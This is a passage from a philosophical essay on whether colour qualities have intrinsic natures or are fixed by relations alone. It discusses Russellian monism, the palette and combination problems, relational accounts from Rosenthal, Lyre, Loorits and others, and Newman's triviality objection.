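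Mendelow then argues that on Pereboom's definitions, even quiddities and structure together won't guarantee experience. Pereboom gives perfect solidity as an example of an absolutely intrinsic property. A brick made of perfectly solid atoms would have this property, whereas a real brick is mostly empty space and is solid only because of how its particles are related. But both bricks would stop your hand. If absolutely intrinsic properties can do only what their structural counterparts do, and structure can't produce experience, then adding them to structure won't produce it either.

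The two bricks show that being absolutely intrinsic isn't enough for a property to explain experience, but they don't show that every absolutely intrinsic property has a structural counterpart. A panqualityist can say that the basic qualities have no such counterpart, but Pereboom's definition doesn't support this further claim.

Pautz raises another puzzle by comparing someone having vivid colour experiences with someone who is unconscious. Russellian monists say that nobody could deduce the difference between them from structure alone, but that someone who also knew the quiddities could. Yet the quiddities are the same in both brains. How could learning something true of both people reveal such a large difference between them?

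The pixel world suggests part of an answer. Two regions could contain the same number of yellow pixels when only one of them contains a yellow face. Someone who knew the arrangements but not the colours couldn't deduce this difference, even though the colours are the same in both regions. But both regions contain yellow, and the difference between having experiences and having none seems more fundamental. On Coleman's view, the unconscious brain can have qualities too but lacks a higher-order thought about them, so the difference depends on how the brain is organised.

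### The palette problem

There seem to be only a handful of fundamental physical properties, and therefore only a handful of quiddities. But people experience a vast range of colours, sounds, tastes, smells and pains, and bats may experience qualities that no human has known. It is hard to explain how so few quiddities could yield so many qualities, and Chalmers calls this the palette problem.

Coleman thinks the real difficulty is explaining how the same ingredients could make a pure blue in one arrangement and the smell of roses in another. Michael Lockwood compares the task to painting a Turner sunset with only black and white paint. Coleman is less worried about having few ingredients to account for many qualities. Adding a little more of one ingredient to a mixture presumably changes the result, so a few ingredients allow limitless combinations. There may also be more ingredients than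 there seem to be. If string theory is right, the basic constituents of matter can vibrate in infinitely many ways, and each way might correspond to a different quality.

Coleman replies that the senses may be less separate than they seem. Perhaps all qualities lie on a continuum, so that one could in principle pass from tastes to sounds in tiny steps, as one can from red to yellow. Taste and smell blend when we eat, and someone falling asleep may not know whether she heard a thump or felt it. Where two senses seem to have nothing in common, humans may lack the qualities that come between them. Coleman takes this suggestion from Charles Hartshorne and imagines that the qualities of a shark's electric sense might lie between colours and tastes.

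Coleman also describes a creature that experiences only colours. Touch gives it blues, sight gives it reds and smell gives it greens, with no shades in between. The creature would probably think that its senses were completely different in kind, although we would call all their qualities colours. The example shows how a continuum could go unnoticed when the qualities in between are missing, but it doesn't show that there is one between blue and the smell of roses. On Rosenthal's method, no series of just noticeable differences leads from a colour to a tone, so Coleman has to suppose that a perceiver with more qualities could complete the series. He accepts that people probably can't directly conceive of the basic ingredients, and hopes that someone will eventually infer what they are like from the qualities we know.

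If this could be done, it would support the argument from resemblance. Red and orange would be alike because they shared many ingredients, and red's nature would explain its place among the colours. But this is a version of the partial-identity account that Broi considers, and it conflicts with revelation in the same way, because a person looking at a red wall isn't aware of any ingredients that also occur in the smell of roses.

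Even if we had the right basic qualities, we would need to understand how they combine. Coleman cites Lucretius, who observed that a perfumer should start with an odourless oil because any smell it had would taint the perfume. Basic qualities should likewise show up in whatever they compose. Red and white are supposed to make pink, but pink is neither red nor white, and a red patch beside a white one looks pink only from a distance. Coleman says that red and white survive in pink as contributions to it, just as separate forces survive in their combined effect, and that the pink would disappear if we could remove the red.

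Another problem is that the red and the white may belong to different particles. Physicists have to treat entangled particles more or less as one item, and Coleman suggests that these particles might become entangled, so that their qualities are no longer separate. This would bring the red and the white together, but it wouldn't explain why the result is pink.

### The combination problem

The palette problem is one part of the combination problem, the problem of how quiddities could add up to human experience. The most familiar version concerns subjects and applies only to panpsychists. An experience seems to need a subject, someone or something that has it. If every electron has experiences, then each is a tiny subject, and billions of them must make up one person. But it seems possible for any group of subjects to exist without forming a further subject. For example, a stadium full of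 people contains many points of view, but that doesn't give the crowd one of its own.

Goff proposes that a special relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding, combines small subjects into a larger one. Chalmers suggests that this relation might be co-consciousness, which holds between experiences that a subject has together. Coleman objects that this describes the desired result without explaining how it comes about. Two experiences can be co-conscious only for some subject, and the relation was supposed to explain how the larger subject exists.

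He contrasts this with the formation of water. Oxygen and hydrogen atoms bond because oxygen has room in its outer shell for the electrons that hydrogen can share. Tiny subjects have no comparable feature that explains why they would bond. If we just stipulate a relation that creates a subject, that relation could equally join qualities that nobody is experiencing, so the tiny subjects add nothing to the explanation. This is a strong objection to panpsychism, although panqualityists still need to explain how awareness begins.

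Panprotopsychists avoid the problem of combining subjects, but they too have to explain how a blue experience could consist of many small things when it seems uniformly blue. One reply, which goes back to Leibniz, is that introspection doesn't represent all of an experience's parts. A taste may seem simple even if it combines sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply is only partial. It stops us from ruling out hidden parts by introspection, but it doesn't explain how those parts produce the blue.

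Critics also use Mary's case against panprotopsychism. If she could learn every truth about the basic properties in her black-and-white room, it seems she still wouldn't know what seeing red is like. In that case, knowing the basic properties would leave the same gap as knowing physical structure. Alter replies that colourless scientific language can express every structural truth but perhaps not every truth about quiddities. This is easier to believe if quiddities are qualities, as Coleman says, than if they are something like solidity, which Mary could apparently understand without leaving the room.

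### How much does structure leave out?

Even if Russellian monists can solve all these problems, it doesn't follow that structure fails to capture the difference between red and green. When a person looks from a tomato to a lettuce, her brain contains the same kinds of particles as before, with the same quiddities. Only their arrangement and interactions change. Given those quiddities, the physical structure of her brain determines which colour she experiences.

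Russellian monism supports the weaker claim that physical structure doesn't determine her experience by itself. Pautz quotes John Hawthorne: "Quiddity switching is what turns the lights on and off." In a possible world with different quiddities, the same structure might produce another quality or no experience at all.

This restricts the cases of inversion that a Russellian monist can use. If each physical property has the same quiddity throughout our world, two people here whose brains have exactly the same physical structure can't have different colour qualities. Invert and Nonvert would need to differ physically or belong to different possible worlds. Even a change of quiddities from one world to another that replaced every quality might not preserve the relations among them. If red and orange share ingredients in one world, their counterparts share the corresponding ingredients in the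 other, but the new ingredients might resemble one another in a different pattern, and then the similarities among the colours could change too.

Robert Howell argues that if a different quiddity could have grounded negative charge, quiddities make no distinctive contribution to what happens physically. Some Russellian monists answer that causes needn't produce their effects in every possible world, so a quiddity could be a cause in the actual world even if another could have taken its place. Others deny that a different quiddity could have grounded negative charge. This protects the causal role of quiddities, but philosophers who take this view can no longer appeal to worlds with the same structure and different quiddities.

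A relationalist could even accept that physical structure isn't enough to explain experience. Quiddities might explain why there is any experience at all, while resemblances among qualities might fix which quality each one is. Coleman's view conflicts with pure relationalism because his basic ingredients have qualitative natures of their own. But if red is a mixture of these ingredients, which mixture it is depends on how much of each it contains and how they combine, so knowing what each ingredient is like wouldn't be enough to tell us what red is.

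## The view that relations alone fix a quality

Relationalists agree that red's place in the right structure fully specifies what red is, but they disagree about which structure that is. It might relate stimuli, experiences or groups of neurons, and a change in someone's eyes or brain can alter one of these structures without altering another.

### Relations among stimuli

Rosenthal's account starts with just-noticeable differences between stimuli. Knowing that an animal detects a stimulus isn't enough for us to identify the resulting quality. If an animal can tell that a light is on but can't tell one light from another, Rosenthal thinks we learn little or nothing about which type of quality the light produces.

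The resulting map covers all the sensory qualities a person can experience, but it doesn't predict which one she will experience on a given occasion. For example, a grey banana can look yellow to people who know what colour bananas usually are. Yellow's position on the map is the same in this case, even though grey things don't usually look yellow.

Holism about qualities is the view that each quality depends on its relations to all the others in its space. Rosenthal calls holism unfounded and thinks it results from treating similarity as basic. On his account, the relations that fix a quality are "highly local", because they hold between a stimulus and its barely distinguishable neighbours.

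Relations to neighbouring colours seem too local to fix a quality on their own. Suppose two people can both just distinguish a light of 505 nanometres from its neighbours at 504 and 506, but the light looks pure green to one of them and slightly bluish to the other. The light's relations to its neighbours are the same for both people, so on this view it should have the same quality for both. Rosenthal could reply that the light lies a different number of distinguishable steps from the ends of each person's spectrum, but then relations to distant colours would also help to fix the quality.

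### Relations among experiences

In *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, Lyre (2022) takes the relations to hold between experiences instead. He assumes that an experience is fully individuated by its place in the structure of its quality space, and that structure in the brain mirrors the structure of that space. For colour, this structure includes every similarity and difference among the colours a person could experience, so Lyre accepts the holism that Rosenthal rejects.

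Lyre uses "mirroring" to mean a homomorphism from brain states to experiences, which is a mapping that takes each relation among the brain states to a corresponding relation among the experiences. Unlike an isomorphism, it can map several brain states to the same experience. Lyre allows this because brains are highly adaptable, and different patterns of activity may realise the same structure of experience.

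He holds that seeing red involves being at a certain location among all possible colour experiences, while some general mechanism in the brain makes the state conscious. He doesn't try to explain why any brain state is conscious.

Lyre also thinks that experiences reduce to brain states, but his two assumptions don't imply this. A dualist could agree that experiences have no nature beyond their relations to one another, and that these relations match those among brain states, but still hold that experiences are non-physical. To exclude dualism, Lyre adds that there is no possible world in which experiences vary independently of the brain. He admits that his only argument for this is that it suits the scientific, physicalist spirit of his view.

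### Relations among hidden parts

Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, looks for the relations beneath the quality. Red seems to have no parts, but Loorits argues that it is really a network of unconscious associations. He takes the idea from Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who suggested roughly the following process:

1. When someone sees a tomato, a small group of neurons, probably between 100 and 1,000 of them, becomes active enough to pass a threshold, and she becomes conscious of red.
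2. This group has connections to many other groups, which reflect her past encounters with red things and associations that evolution has built in.
3. The other groups become slightly more active but stay below the threshold, so she isn't conscious of any single association.
4. Together they still affect the parts of her brain that plan behaviour, so she notices something rich and specific that she can't break down.

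These networks lie within one brain, and a duplicate of the brain would have them too, so they are intrinsic to the person. But they are extrinsic to the group of neurons for red, which would lose its quality if someone cut its connections. Loorits adds that one could also read quality-space accounts this way, taking the network to be a quality's similarities to other qualities.

Loorits's main illustration comes from Dennett. A low note on a guitar seems to be a single, simple sound. After hearing its overtones separately, a listener can pick them out in the original note, and she seems to understand why a guitar sounds as it does. Loorits predicts that if scientists could stimulate the right groups of neurons, people would notice the components of red in the same way. He accepts that a quality that could not be broken down in this way would count against his theory.

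The guitar example shows that a quality can have parts that a person hasn't noticed. But it doesn't show that qualities consist of parts that have no quality, because each overtone is itself a sound with its own quality. Loorits replies that most components have no quality until they become conscious, when each acquires one from its own network of associations. That makes the theory consistent, but it also limits what the experiment could show, because a component already has a quality by the time a person notices it.

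Loorits has apparently come to doubt that his theory solves the whole problem. Closer to Truth's *Loorits's Structural Realism* says that when the writer George Musser met him, Musser found that Loorits "had gone off the idea". Musser reported in 2023 that Loorits now thinks qualities may well consist of hidden relations, but that a hard problem remains because people seem to experience qualities without being aware of any relational components. This is a doubt about whether hidden relations can explain how red seems, not a return to the intrinsic view. Not noticing the parts of red would explain why we can't list them, but perhaps not why we experience redness instead of a vague jumble.

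### Relations to every other experience

In 2021 the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and the mathematician Hayato Saigo proposed a relational definition of consciousness that uses category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y followed by an arrow from Y to Z gives an arrow from X to Z, and every object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing. Here the objects can be experiences, and the arrows can represent relations such as similarity.

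The approach draws on a theorem called the Yoneda lemma, which implies that an object's relations, or arrows, to all the objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism. If every object has the same arrows to X as to X′, and the arrows combine in the same way, then X and X′ are isomorphic, and nothing expressed by the arrows can distinguish them. The lemma alone does not prove that red is nothing but its relations.

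A version for distances shows what the lemma provides. Let d(Y, X) be the distance from a hue Y to a hue X, and suppose that d(Y, X) = d(Y, X′) for every Y. Since X is itself a hue, we can set Y = X, which gives d(X, X′) = d(X, X) = 0. Different hues are never at distance zero, so X and X′ are the same hue. Two different hues must therefore differ in their distances from at least one hue.

In the rectangle of four hues from the first section, the distances for red and green are as follows.

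| | From red | From yellow | From green | From blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To red** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **To green** | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The rows differ, as the lemma requires. But if we erase the headings and ignore the order of the numbers, both rows contain 0, 3, 4 and 5. We can tell red from green only if we already know which distance is from yellow and which is from blue. The proof also relies on a label for the hue itself, because it uses the fact that X is at distance zero from X. So the lemma can't pick out red for someone who doesn't yet know which hue is which.

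Relations distinguish the hues of the lopsided shape without labels only because that shape has no symmetry. The lemma holds for both the lopsided shape and the rectangle, so it can't explain why relations distinguish the hues in one but not the other. Even when relations distinguish red from every other colour, they may not constitute red, as the example of atomic numbers showed.

The accounts therefore place red in rather different structures:

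| Account | Related items | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Stimuli, and through them qualities | Being just noticeably different |
| Lyre | All possible experiences of one sense | Similarity and difference |
| Loorits | Unconscious associations, realised by groups of neurons | Connections in a network |
| Tsuchiya and Saigo | Experiences | Arrows, which can represent similarity |

### Reasons for the relational view

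The most practical reason for the view is that it makes qualities describable. Rosenthal's point that red is easy to describe by comparison and hard to describe alone applies to every version. He also suggests why so many people resist the relational view. Galileo held that mathematics describes the physical world, and later thinkers concluded that colours, as they appear to us, could not be part of that world. They located colours in the mind instead, but still thought of them as they appear. Rosenthal thinks this was a mistake, because we ordinarily take a tomato to be red whether or not anyone is looking, so we never needed to think of colour just as an appearance. This history may explain the appeal of the intrinsic view, but it does not show that the view is false.

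Relations are also easier to test. An experimenter can check whether someone distinguishes two lights, or finds one colour more similar to a second than to a third, but can't check directly whether their experience has some indescribable property.

Lyre argues from the way nervous systems work that the content of perception is relational. Light, pressure and chemicals all cause electrical activity at the sense organs, but the nervous system does not transmit the stimuli's own natures. Neurons pass on changes and differences, such as differences in how often and when they fire. This resembles Clark's argument from the cones and has the same gap, since the resulting brain states could still have intrinsic properties.

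Two examples that Lyre takes from other philosophers are no more decisive. David Papineau points out that people can distinguish millions of colours but can't identify them all without comparing them. Yet people are also better at saying which of two sticks is longer than at giving the length of either, and length isn't obviously a relation to other sticks. Alistair Isaac discusses someone who puts a cooled hand and a warmed hand into the same lukewarm water, which feels warm to the first and cool to the second. Each sensation correctly registers the difference in temperature between the hand and the water, but the feeling of warmth might depend on that difference without consisting in relations to other feelings.

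Lyre's view is most attractive for how it links qualities to the brain. If red is only a place in a structure, finding that structure in the brain would explain why a certain state is an experience of red and not of green. On the intrinsic view, someone could know the whole structure and still ask why it comes with these qualities. Lyre says he has neither a clear proof of structuralism nor a knockout argument against the alternative, so he relies on structuralism's overall plausibility. Its explanation is simpler, but that makes it better only if the structure leaves out nothing about the qualities.

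### The method without the metaphysical claim

Scientists can have most of these benefits without deciding whether relations alone fix a quality. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, favours the relational view but argues that the structuralist method doesn't depend on it. Researchers need only assume that relations identify qualities and brain states well enough to match them up, which Kob calls a methodological form of holism.

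His main example is an experiment by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, who showed people eight colours of equal brightness and saturation, spaced evenly around a colour circle. They recorded activity in several visual areas of the brain and used a statistical technique to reduce each pattern to a few main dimensions. In area V4, the patterns formed something like the colour circle, with the pattern for red closer to the one for orange than to the one for green. In V1, which processes visual information earlier, the patterns also carried enough information to identify the colours, but their arrangement did not match how people experience hues.

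Kob concludes that V4 is a candidate for the neural basis of colour experience and V1 is not. His conclusion also assumes that the neural basis of an experience must share the experience's structure, a claim he has defended with Fink and Lyre. Someone who thinks qualities have intrinsic natures can accept that assumption, because brain states with similar qualities might well be similar themselves. Someone could also reject it and say that V1 contributes to the experience in some less orderly way. Kob cautions that researchers choose how many dimensions to keep, and that the brain may not process colour along those dimensions.

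Representational similarity analysis avoids that choice. Researchers make one table of how different each pair of stimuli seems to people, and another of how different the brain's responses to each pair are. They then calculate the correlation between the two tables, which gives a degree of match rather than a yes or no. The correlation is perfect if every difference in one table is twice the corresponding difference in the other, so this measure ignores the overall size of the differences.

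The tables also contain more than structure. Their rows and columns stand for the same stimuli in the same order, so researchers already know which brain response goes with the red chip. The Yoneda lemma assumes that such labels are given. Using them in an experiment is reasonable, but a successful match then doesn't show that structure alone would have been enough to identify red.

The experiences are also difficult to measure. People's similarity judgements depend on context, and the judged difference between two things can change with the order of comparison. Kob describes an alternative that uses reaction times. Participants look for a picture of one kind among pictures of another, and researchers treat a slower search as a sign of greater similarity. People take longer to find a car among houses than a face among houses. This method doesn't require ratings, but a slow response could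 reflect some stage of processing other than the experience.

Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, wants theories to predict what experiences are like. He compares other predictions to the *linea nigra*, a dark line that can appear on a pregnant woman's abdomen. We can tell from the line that a birth is coming, but not what colour the baby's hair will be. Similarly, we might be able to tell from a brain signal when someone is conscious, but nothing about what her experience is like.

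Fink therefore distinguishes four kinds of test. A theory might predict which creatures are conscious, when they are conscious, what they are conscious of, or how they experience it. He prefers tests of the last kind, which he calls How-Tests. For colour, researchers could use someone's brain activity to predict which of two new shades will look more like orange to her, and then ask her.

A How-Test requires similar brain states to go with similar experiences in some systematic way. Supervenience, the claim that there is no difference in experience without a difference in the brain, is too weak to guarantee this, because it allows two almost identical brain states to go with experiences of very different colours. Fink thinks that the How-Test's requirement, taken as a claim about reality, motivates a form of structuralism, though he accepts that it would not close the explanatory gap between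 brain and experience.

The connection doesn't require the purely relational view. We can predict which of two parcels is heavier from how far each one stretches a spring, and the lengths will be related in the same way as the weights. But a parcel's mass doesn't consist in how it compares with other parcels. A successful How-Test would be good evidence that experiences and brain states have matching structures, and both sides could explain the match.

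### When colour vision changes

The two sides do differ about what happens to a quality when the rest of its space changes. Lyre compares the structure of experience to an elastic web, in which adding or removing one point can shift much of the rest. Suppose someone has the four hues of the lopsided shape and loses green. Red is still 3 units from yellow and 5 from blue, and yellow and blue are still 6.3 units apart. Strict holism implies that red has become a different quality, because it is no longer 5 units from green. That seems odd if tomatoes, lemons and the sky still look exactly as similar to one another as they did before.

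A relationalist could instead require only part of the structure to stay the same. The three remaining hues fit into the original shape in just one way, with each in its old position, so there is a good structural reason to call one of them red. But the relationalist must then say how much of the structure has to survive, because if yellow and blue disappeared as well, red would have no distances to other hues left to compare.

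Real colour blindness changes more than one point in the colour space. Lyre predicts that people with red–green colour blindness, besides failing to distinguish red from green, experience every colour differently from people with ordinary colour vision. A defender of the intrinsic view could say that their blue may be the same as anyone else's. Suppose someone with one colour-blind eye and one ordinary eye looked at the sky with each in turn and saw the same blue. The defender could cite this as evidence, but Lyre could reply that a single colour space serves both her eyes, so her case is weak evidence about people who have always been colour-blind.

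He finds a more familiar example in hearing. As people age, they stop hearing the highest pitches, and a tone that used to sound high may come to sound very high. They often don't notice, because the whole range has changed. But the tone might be higher only relative to what the person can still hear, while its pitch quality stays the same, just as a child can become the tallest in a class without growing if the taller children leave. On Rosenthal's local account, the quality should stay the same as long as the person can still distinguish the tone from the tones closest to it in pitch.

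A fourth type of cone would create the opposite problem. Most people have three types, and to them a mixture of red light at 620 nanometres and green light at 530 can look exactly like yellow light at 580. Suppose someone gained a fourth type that responded differently to the mixture and the pure light, and she learned to tell them apart. She would see at least two yellows where she used to see one. According to holism, neither is her old yellow, and her red has changed too. On Rosenthal's account, red would stay the same if it gained no new neighbours, but a new type of cone would probably add differences throughout the colour space.

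One could match her old yellow with a region of the new space that contains both new yellows, using the regions that Lee introduced for imprecise qualities. This fits the change in her abilities, since both lights used to look the same yellow to her. But her old yellow was a single point in her old space, and the change in her eyes can't have made an earlier experience less precise.

Alternatively, the old three-dimensional space might survive as a slice of the new four-dimensional one. But there may be many such slices. If we trace the same drawing onto every sheet in a stack of paper, the distances within each drawing are the same, so we can't use them to identify the original. Similarly, structure might not determine which of the new yellows, if either, is the old one.

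Kob points out, in defence of the method, that structures can match to different degrees. A relationalist can extend this point to the qualities themselves. Perhaps there is no strict fact about whether her red is the same, only about how similar its old and new places are. To measure that similarity, we have to decide which colours correspond. Researchers do this by using the same stimuli before and after, but a relationalist who does so must count relations to stimuli as part of what fixes a quality, as Rosenthal does.

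On any of these replies, people with different colour spaces may rarely have exactly the same qualities. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made a similar complaint about holistic theories of meaning, on which two people who differed in one belief might mean different things by all their words. Lyre and Kob are right that this is less worrying for qualities. People must share meanings to understand one another, but they can agree to call tomatoes "red" without having exactly the same experience. It is harder to accept that one person's red changes whenever any other colour does. Lyre extends his holism across the senses, so a change in hearing could in principle affect red, though he expects such influences to be weak. His evidence that the senses affect one another shows that a change in one may cause a change in another, but not that red partly consists in its relations to sounds.

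### A creature with only one quality

Joseph Levine suggests that someone might have only reddish experiences. This case is harder for relationalists to answer if we reduce the reds to a single shade. One creature could have only ever experienced that shade, and another only middle C. Each would have a single quality with no others to relate it to, so the two structures would be the same. If a quality is only its place among the creature's other qualities, nothing makes the first creature's quality red and the second's a sound.

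Letting the experiences come and go doesn't help, because both creatures would then have the same contrast between having an experience and having none. Rosenthal could distinguish them by their stimuli, since one detects light and the other sound. But suppose a third creature detects the same light by experiencing only blue. It makes the same discriminations as the creature that experiences only red, so on Rosenthal's account their experiences can't differ in quality.

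Loorits can appeal to more relations, because his networks consist of unconscious associations. A creature with only one conscious quality could still have many of these associations, and they could differ from another creature's. This reply works only if the associations can exist without the creature ever being conscious of what they stand for. A defender of the relational view could instead place the creature's quality in a space of all possible qualities, including ones the creature will never have. But they would then have to explain why the quality belongs at red's position and not at blue's, and a defender of the intrinsic view will say that it belongs there because of its own nature.

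Relationalists can also deny that such a creature is possible. Rosenthal mentions that when people look at a uniform field of colour, they typically become disoriented and hallucinate. This suggests that human vision needs contrast to work properly, but those people can already see many colours, and a simpler creature might not need contrast.

The reply that best fits Lyre's view is that the creature could be conscious, but its experience would not be of red or any other specific quality. He already separates what makes a state conscious from what gives it its particular character, and a creature with one quality would have only the first. This is hard to imagine, since any experience we picture has some particular character. But we picture it using our own colour vision, in which red already has a place among the other colours, so we may not be imagining a creature with only one quality.

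## Whether a purely relational account is empty

Critics who call the purely relational view empty may be making either of two complaints, and a relationalist could answer one without answering the other. The first is that the view is trivial. If a relationalist claims only that some items stand in a certain pattern of relations, the claim is true of any collection with the right number of members, so we learn nothing about colour from it. The second is that if qualities have no natures apart from their relations, there seems to be nothing for the relations to hold between.

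### Three colours and three objects

The charge of triviality comes from a dispute about physics. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception allows us to infer only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that, if so, we know almost nothing about that world. Kleiner quotes Newman's central claim in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*: "Any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W", as long as it has the right number of members.

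Suppose that red and orange are 2 units apart, orange and green 4, and red and green 5. The distances all differ, so each colour has a unique place in the structure. But we could assign the same three numbers to the pairs formed by a spoon, a bicycle and the Moon, so the structure alone doesn't determine that its members are colours.

1. Match each colour with one object: red with the spoon, orange with the bicycle, and green with the Moon.
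2. Define a new relation among the objects, D, by copying the distances. Red and orange are 2 units apart, so let D be 2 for the spoon and the bicycle. In the same way, let D be 4 for the bicycle and the Moon, and 5 for the spoon and the Moon.
3. Compare the two sets. Each colour has its own object, no object is left over, and every distance between two colours equals the value of D for the matching objects. The matching is therefore an isomorphism.

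In mathematics, D is a relation even though the spoon and the bicycle have nothing to do with each other, because a relation is just a collection of ordered lists of items. Each list in D contains two objects and a number. Such a collection exists whenever its members do, whether or not anything connects the objects. The same steps work for any structure and any collection with the same number of members.

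So "these three things stand in some relation with distances 2, 4 and 5" is true of the spoon, the bicycle and the Moon, and of any other three things. We can also define a relation on the same objects in which every distance is 4. The statement excludes only collections with more or fewer than three members.

This problem is even worse for a theory of what red is than for a theory of what we can know. If being red consists in having a certain place in this structure under some relation or other, then the spoon is red, because it has that place under D. If we match the objects differently, the Moon is red as well. Adding more colours doesn't help, because we can add more objects. Making the structure asymmetrical doesn't help either, because the three colours already have no automorphism except the identity.

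Kleiner shows how the problem arises for research on consciousness. When researchers say that experience has a certain structure, they usually mean that its items are qualities of experience and that a relation of the stated form exists among them. The second claim adds only the number of qualities. With other people, we can avoid this problem by pointing at coloured chips and saying that we mean the similarity they notice between the chips. Even pointing requires some shared understanding. Kleiner cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a sample teaches someone the word "sepia" only if she already knows that the word names a colour. With an animal that has no language, a researcher can only describe the structure abstractly.

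### Does the argument show that qualities have natures?

Kleiner reports that William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup both take the argument to show that consciousness has intrinsic properties. Seager writes that the appeal to intrinsic natures is "exactly what is required" to avoid the problem.

But giving the items intrinsic natures doesn't block the construction. The spoon, the bicycle and the Moon have many properties of their own, and D still exists. Even if we knew exactly what red, orange and green are like, it would be trivial that some relation holds among them with distances 2, 4 and 5, or with those numbers in any other order. Natures help only if they determine which relation we are talking about, as they do if red resembles orange because of what each colour is like.

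Seager and Brüntrup can answer that it doesn't matter if the structural statement is trivial, because someone who knows the natures already knows more than structure. That is true, but it shows only that natures would give us something to know, and specifying the relation would too. The statement that three things lie 2, 4 and 5 metres apart is informative, and false of the spoon, the bicycle and the Moon, even though it doesn't describe what the three things are like. Lyre makes this point with the symbol ">", which could mean "older than", "more jealous than" or "has 5,417 more protons than" until someone specifies what it stands for.

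The natural response is therefore that only real relations count, not ones someone has defined by making a list. Newman anticipated this, and *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* quotes his complaint that the defence then has to distinguish "trivial" relations from "important" ones, which he considered much less tenable. The paper proposes its own impartial test, which gives priority to structure people find in their observations over structure they derive from an earlier theory. D is inferior by this test because we made it by copying the distances between colours. That gives a scientist good reason to ignore D, but what makes an experience an experience of red shouldn't depend on which relation someone described first.

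D has the same pattern as colour similarity, so a relationalist needs some other way to exclude it, one that involves more than the pattern.

### Experienced similarity

The most direct answer is that colours are related by experienced similarity. D is not that relation, because a spoon and a bicycle are not qualities of experience.

Rudolf Carnap tried to describe all experiences by one relation of this kind. Nelson Goodman objected that a single relation is too poor to capture them, and Chalmers looks for something richer on Carnap's behalf. Suppose experience is entirely visual and two numbers give each location in the visual field. A person's whole experience is then a function that assigns every location the three numbers for its colour. Chalmers uses the term "phenomenal structuralism" for the view that such descriptions capture everything about experience. He develops the view to find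 its best version, and then rejects it.

Newman's problem comes back if any assignment of numbers counts as a dimension of experience. We could rank colours alphabetically by their English names, giving blue −1, green −⅓, red ⅓ and yellow 1, but nothing about how the colours look corresponds to this ranking. If we allowed dimensions like this, we could choose three of them so that a set of musical notes had the same coordinates as a set of colours. Chalmers therefore suggests that the dimensions must correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of experience.

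This reply adds the ideas of experience and of a natural dimension to the pattern. Chalmers compares the idea of experience to the unexplained notions of law and spacetime in structural descriptions of physics, and says the result is at least weakly structural. In later work, which Kleiner discusses, he accepts that any such construction needs "something extra-logical in the base" because of Newman's problem.

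Kleiner mentions two objections to relying on natural relations. The first is that scientists may change their minds about which relations are natural. This doesn't seem serious, because a relation can be natural even if scientists think it isn't. The second is that we may need non-structural language to tell natural relations from unnatural ones. A relationalist can accept this if they are content with experienced similarity, but not if they want nothing but structure.

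The repaired claim is informative, because most sets of three qualities don't resemble one another in the pattern of red, orange and green, but it may not be informative enough. If three musical notes happened to differ by 2, 4 and 5 units of experienced similarity, they would fit the description as well as the colours do. Unlike D, the relation among the notes is a genuine similarity among qualities, so the case is like replacing every colour with an alien quality. Chalmers thinks a phenomenal structuralist would be most consistent in denying that the full structure leaves anything open. Such a structuralist would say that if all the relations among the notes matched those among the colours, the notes would be colours.

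### Relations that come and go with experience

Kleiner tries to avoid the problem by redefining what it means for experience to have a structure. He still requires the items to be qualities of experience, but he also requires each mathematical relation to correspond to a higher-order property, such as the experienced similarity of two shades.

For Kleiner, such a property corresponds to the relation if every change in the experience that preserves one also preserves the other. The property's existence alone isn't enough, since it might have nothing to do with the relation. Requiring it to involve the same number of items is still too weak, because very different relations can hold between two items.

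Suppose a relation called "near" holds between red and orange and between orange and yellow, but not between red and green. Someone sees a red patch beside an orange one, and the patches look alike. If the orange patch turns green, the colours are no longer near and the patches no longer look alike. If the red patch turns yellow instead, the colours are still near and the patches still look alike. If, in every such case, the patches look alike exactly when their colours are near, nearness is part of the structure of experience.

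A relation defined by a list might hold between red and green and between orange and yellow, but between no other colours. It still holds when a red patch beside a green one turns into an orange patch beside a yellow one. But a strong contrast has become a mild one, and it is hard to find anything in the experience that is present for both pairs and absent for all others. If there is no such feature, the listed relation fails the test.

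The test excludes D and most relations like it. Kleiner also suggests that his result challenges Chalmers's conclusion that we need something beyond logic. His condition requires only that a suitable property exist, without naming any particular quality. But that property has to be a property of experience, and "experience" isn't a term of logic, so Chalmers's conclusion seems to stand.

The test is also of limited use to someone who holds that relations constitute qualities. To apply it, we must be able to say that a patch was orange and is now green, so we need to know what makes a quality the same or different across a change. Kleiner takes the qualities as given and explains what it means to attribute a structure to them. This keeps the study of quality spaces from being trivial, but defenders of the intrinsic view can accept it too.

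Kleiner argues that a single relation fails the test if its only automorphism is the identity. This would create a further difficulty for relationalists, who need a structure of that kind if every colour is to have a unique place. On Kleiner's account, the unique places would have to come from several relations together, each with symmetries that the others lack.

Kleiner's formal definitions don't seem to have this consequence. Among yellow, orange and red, the relation "lighter than" has no automorphism except the identity, since any rearrangement would put a darker colour in a lighter one's place. Suppose someone sees orange beside red, and then yellow beside orange. Both times, the first colour is lighter than the second and she experiences a difference in lightness. The change preserves both the relation and the experienced property, as the definition requires, but it is not an automorphism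 of the three colours. Kleiner's proof covers only relations that no change preserves for any of the items they relate, which is a much stronger condition than having no symmetry. So a relationalist can probably use his definition without giving up asymmetrical relations.

### Relations in space and time

Lyre treats Newman's objection as a problem about how the brain represents the world. He thinks the nervous system passes on only differences, so it might seem that a brain could register only that things outside it stand in some relation with the same structure as its own activity, which is trivial.

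He answers that relations in space and time are an exception. If someone touches your arm in two places, one after the other, the touches activate two nerve fibres in different places, in the same order. Both orders are orders in time, so the touches and the nerve signals share a relation and not just a pattern.

This helps even with non-spatial stimuli, because the senses overlap. A person can see a black surface in the sun and feel that it is hot, or hear a deep bass note and feel it in her stomach. Sight and hearing are thus connected to touch, which Lyre thinks anchors the whole system in the world.

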